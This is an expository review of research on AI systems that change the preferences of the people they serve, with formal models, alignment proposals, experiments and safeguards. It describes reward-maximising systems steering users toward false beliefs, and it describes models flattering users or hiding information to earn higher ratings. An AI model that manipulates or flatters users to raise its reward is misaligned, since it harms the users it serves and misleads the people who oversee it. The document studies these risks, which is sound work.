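In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can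 change the cognitive state as well as the world.

In the main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to his original state. Bob scores the two actions differently in each state.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
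| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his preferences at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because the original Bob judges only the first step, so the system converts him. Converting him would score −300 if the original Bob judged all three steps, and +300 if the converted Bob did. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, since no course of action is best by both standards.

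The original Bob could have put his dislike at −1,000, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and each could keep trying to outweigh the other. Adding their scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

The same numbers describe a more appealing case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has nudged her and she feels energetic, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let the system convert Bob. A rule based only on the scores and how they change has to treat the two cases alike. A fuller description could distinguish them, for example by recording that the conspiracy theories are false, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could include everything that matters in every case.

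### How far ahead the system looks

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the system counts. With a horizon of two steps, converting Bob yields −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing yields 20, so the system leaves him alone. A short horizon can make influence yield less reward than doing nothing, and it also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve.

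A long horizon has the opposite effect. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two reward functions and a permanent switch between them. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that adds up rewards as they occur will bring about the switch once its horizon is long enough. An initial loss of reward only makes the required horizon longer. Even if the original Bob scored his first conspiracy theory at −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total reward with a horizon of 113 steps.

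Short horizons also cause problems, because the system ignores harm that comes later. Clickbait wins a click today but erodes the user's trust, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. An assistant that aims only to please the manager today has a reason to flatter her, though none to spend months wearing her down.

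### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Since no horizon removes every incentive to influence people, Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment on several small examples. The notions differ in whose evaluations the system should maximise. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

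| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | No | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
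| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | No |

If the system relies on a person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by changing the standard it must meet, but it can block changes that the person would welcome. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and steer him back if he drifts away. Relying on initial preferences can also permit unwanted influence. Derek initially wants poetry, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then scores every step at −10.

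Three of the notions use the person's current preferences. A system that maximizes real-time reward persuades Bob to believe conspiracy theories. One that maximizes myopic reward doesn't try to change his beliefs at first, but it shows him clickbait and would keep showing him conspiracy theories if he already believed them. The constrained version requires his preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. This prevents unwanted influence, but it also forbids a tutor from getting a student interested in history.

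Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight, which is reasonable unless the system has influenced that later judgment. Even with a horizon of one step, the system scores higher by converting Bob, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes gives the conversion 100, while the original Bob would have given inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles final reward. People rate a response after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

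The last three notions go beyond the preferences the person actually has during the interaction. Natural shifts reward lets people change as they would have anyway, but it doesn't aim to help them change in better ways. It also fails Derek, whose ambition would have lasted if the assistant had done nothing. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but which version is right is the question at issue.

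ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. A tutor could pass this test if the student considered the lessons worthwhile both before and after taking them. But the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theory and the tired Diana objects to any nudge, so in both cases the system does nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so the rule would probably recommend it very often.

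Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, so the results show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. The results also don't rule out another notion that works. Carroll and colleagues suggest only that there may be no straightforward solution, and they point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

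The model's reward functions also score actions and cannot directly represent a person's views about being influenced. Friends rely on such views. If Diana says on Sunday, "Push me tomorrow, whatever I tell you then," and Bob has never said anything of the kind, that is a good reason to treat them differently.

### Conditions on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran make such views central to their proposal, Constructive Alignment. They treat influence on preferences as unavoidable and ask how to govern it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. For example, a manager may want to skip a client lunch today, but also aim to keep the client, see herself as reliable, and value her family's security.

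They also separate what the system does, such as recommending a lunch, from how it presents things, such as whether the "accept" button is larger than the "decline" button. Designers control the presentation. The system should then maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five conditions.

1. Inner coherence: the conflict between her layers of preference stays below a limit.
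2. Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit.
3. Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
4. Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind her preferences do not grow.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

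For bounded influence, the system calculates the gap at each point in time between her expected preferences with the system and those under the baseline. Each gap must stay below one limit and their sum below another. Suppose her liking for client lunches would stay at 3 out of 10 for four weeks without the assistant's remarks, but rises to 3.5, 4, 4.5 and then 5 with them. The gaps add up to 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5. If her liking jumped to 5 in the first week and stayed there, they would add up to 8. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on single gaps to slow change down, but the largest gap is 2 in both cases, so only the limit on the sum distinguishes gradual change from sudden change.

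Inner coherence also has a loophole. If long hours conflict with the manager's commitment to her family, the conflict shrinks if she works less or if she comes to care less about her family. Kanwal and Tran clearly want her to work less, but their formula measures only the amount of conflict.

Reflective endorsement raises the hardest problem, because the person looking back has preferences that the system helped to produce. Bob the conspiracy theorist passes the test because he is delighted with how things went, so the other conditions have to rule out his case. Epistemic integrity would, because the conspiracy theories gave him false beliefs. But if the assistant has talked the manager into enjoying long lunches, she need not believe anything false, and only bounded influence would rule out her case.

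Bounded influence needs a baseline, and choosing one means deciding what counts as normal development of her preferences. Kanwal and Tran admit that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences would get worse if left alone. They do not specify the baseline or any of the limits, and they have not tested the proposal.

The manager cannot judge the lunches neutrally, because she had not tried them at first and later got used to them. She can, however, judge the assistant's methods of persuasion in advance, with less at stake. For example, she might agree that the assistant may tell her once what a lunch could achieve but may not bring it up again if she declines. A later reviewer can then check whether the assistant kept to that agreement without deciding whether her earlier or later view of the lunches was right.

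### Standards that form along the way

*Constructive Alignment* assumes that the system can estimate how a person's preferences would have developed. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that some tasks have no settled standard to estimate until the work is under way. They call this target emergence, where the target is whatever determines what counts as success.

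A target can emerge through interaction in three ways. Interaction can reveal the target, as when a researcher knows her main point but finds the words for it only after comparing drafts. It can refine the target, as when "persuasive" becomes "clear, rigorous and accessible". In the strongest case, called constitution, the standard itself changes, as when someone asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that she wants a warm neighbourhood café.

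Fourati and colleagues argue that if a very capable system predicted the café and drew it straight away, the manager might turn it down because she hadn't made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the system wins her over with an explanation, they count the explanation as a compressed form of the same process. This preserves their claim that people must take part, but only by counting one persuasive message as taking part. Their account would then be compatible with a system that decides what the manager should want and talks her into it.

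They do see this danger, and they distinguish influence from manipulation. A system manipulates a person when it steers her while undermining her ability to notice, inspect, contest or redirect the steering. They also warn of target collapse, in which a system offers everyone similar options and many people end up with similar standards.

Fourati and colleagues propose a study in which experts design a chart to communicate a scientific result while an AI system suggests versions. Researchers would track the experts' criteria as well as their charts. An expert might first want simplicity and later give more weight to accessibility. As in the test of whether shoppers discover or construct their preferences, the researchers would examine whether people who start with similar criteria end with different ones after seeing different suggestions.

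Fourati and colleagues acknowledge that unstable preferences or ordinary changes of mind could look the same as changes caused by the system's suggestions. A comparison group that states its criteria twice without seeing any suggestions would show how much criteria shift anyway.

### What experiments have measured

The most direct test so far comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Each participant worked on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about values after each one. For the second dilemma, three groups talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a fourth read a fixed text of considerations drawn from the same three models. The models' instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations.

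After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal values, mainly achievement and power, relative to social ones such as caring for others. The shift was small to moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations compared with the group that read the text. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system. Because the text was also AI-generated, the study measured the difference between conversation and reading, and would have missed any effect common to both.

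Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether people would rather confide in a human or an AI system, a preference that matters to AI companies. In two experiments, participants chose one or the other and then talked by text for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner. Those assigned to the AI became more willing to choose an AI afterwards, including those who had asked for a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI system for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

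Some of this may be ordinary learning, since a person who expects a chatbot to be useless and finds it helpful has good reason to use it again. But preferences shifted toward the chatbot even among people who hadn't wanted it, and people can't learn from five minutes of sympathy how relying on it for a year would affect their friendships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering assistants can make other people seem less rewarding over time.

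By contrast, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that ordinary conversation with a language model about debate motions barely changed people's opinions. The model's stated position shifted by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, usually towards the person's. Opinions that people have already formed may be harder to change than the weight they give to values in an unfamiliar dilemma.

The evidence is thin. These studies cover values, opinions and the choice of a confidant, but not the kind of preference an assistant learns at work, such as whether to accept lunch from a client. They also tested existing assistants without varying their training, so they can't show that training for satisfaction taught the assistants to influence people. Carroll and colleagues explain why it might, and the experiments show that some influence occurs, but it is still an inference that the training causes it.

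### Safeguards that could be tried now

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that offering a balanced set of options, the most obvious precaution, isn't enough, since their models influenced people without recommending anything. A set of options is also never quite neutral, because adding an extreme option can make the middle one more attractive. A three-hour lunch on the list, for example, can make ninety minutes look modest. The assistant could vary which options it shows and in what order. Each set would still influence the manager, but the sets would be less likely to keep pushing her in one direction.

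Disclosure has not worked well as a protection against AI influence. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes despite warnings, and AI persuaded people despite disclosure. In their own study, participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much their views shifted. Telling the manager that "suggestions may influence you" is therefore unlikely to protect her, though a record of the actual suggestions would help her review a decision later.

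Delay looks more promising for brief effects. If the assistant waits until the next morning to turn her answer about lunches into a standing rule, a shift like the one in Rahman and colleagues' study may have faded. But they measured the fading on a new dilemma, so participants might still have given the same advice on the old one. Delay also does little against stronger or repeated influence. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, a five-minute chat with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

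Comparing users' preferences with an uninfluenced baseline is easier than the theory suggests. A developer could withhold suggestions from a random group of users and see whether the others' preferences drift away from theirs. This would show a design's average effect, but not its effect on any one person. To test the effect on one user, the assistant could comment on a random half of her lunch invitations. If she accepted 12 of 20 with a comment and 6 of 20 without, the comments may be swaying her, but a difference that size could be chance. Comments on some invitations could also change how she sees the rest, which would hide part of the effect.

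The user's later review has the same weakness as reflective endorsement. It also has a second weakness, because experiments on choice blindness show that people readily defend choices they never made. The assistant should therefore not begin by showing the manager her rule and asking whether she still agrees. It could first have her decide on five invitations afresh, then show her the rule, what she said before she had one, and every remark the assistant made in between. She may approve of all of it because her tastes have changed, so the developer shouldn't treat her approval as proof that the influence was harmless, or train the assistant to maximise that approval.
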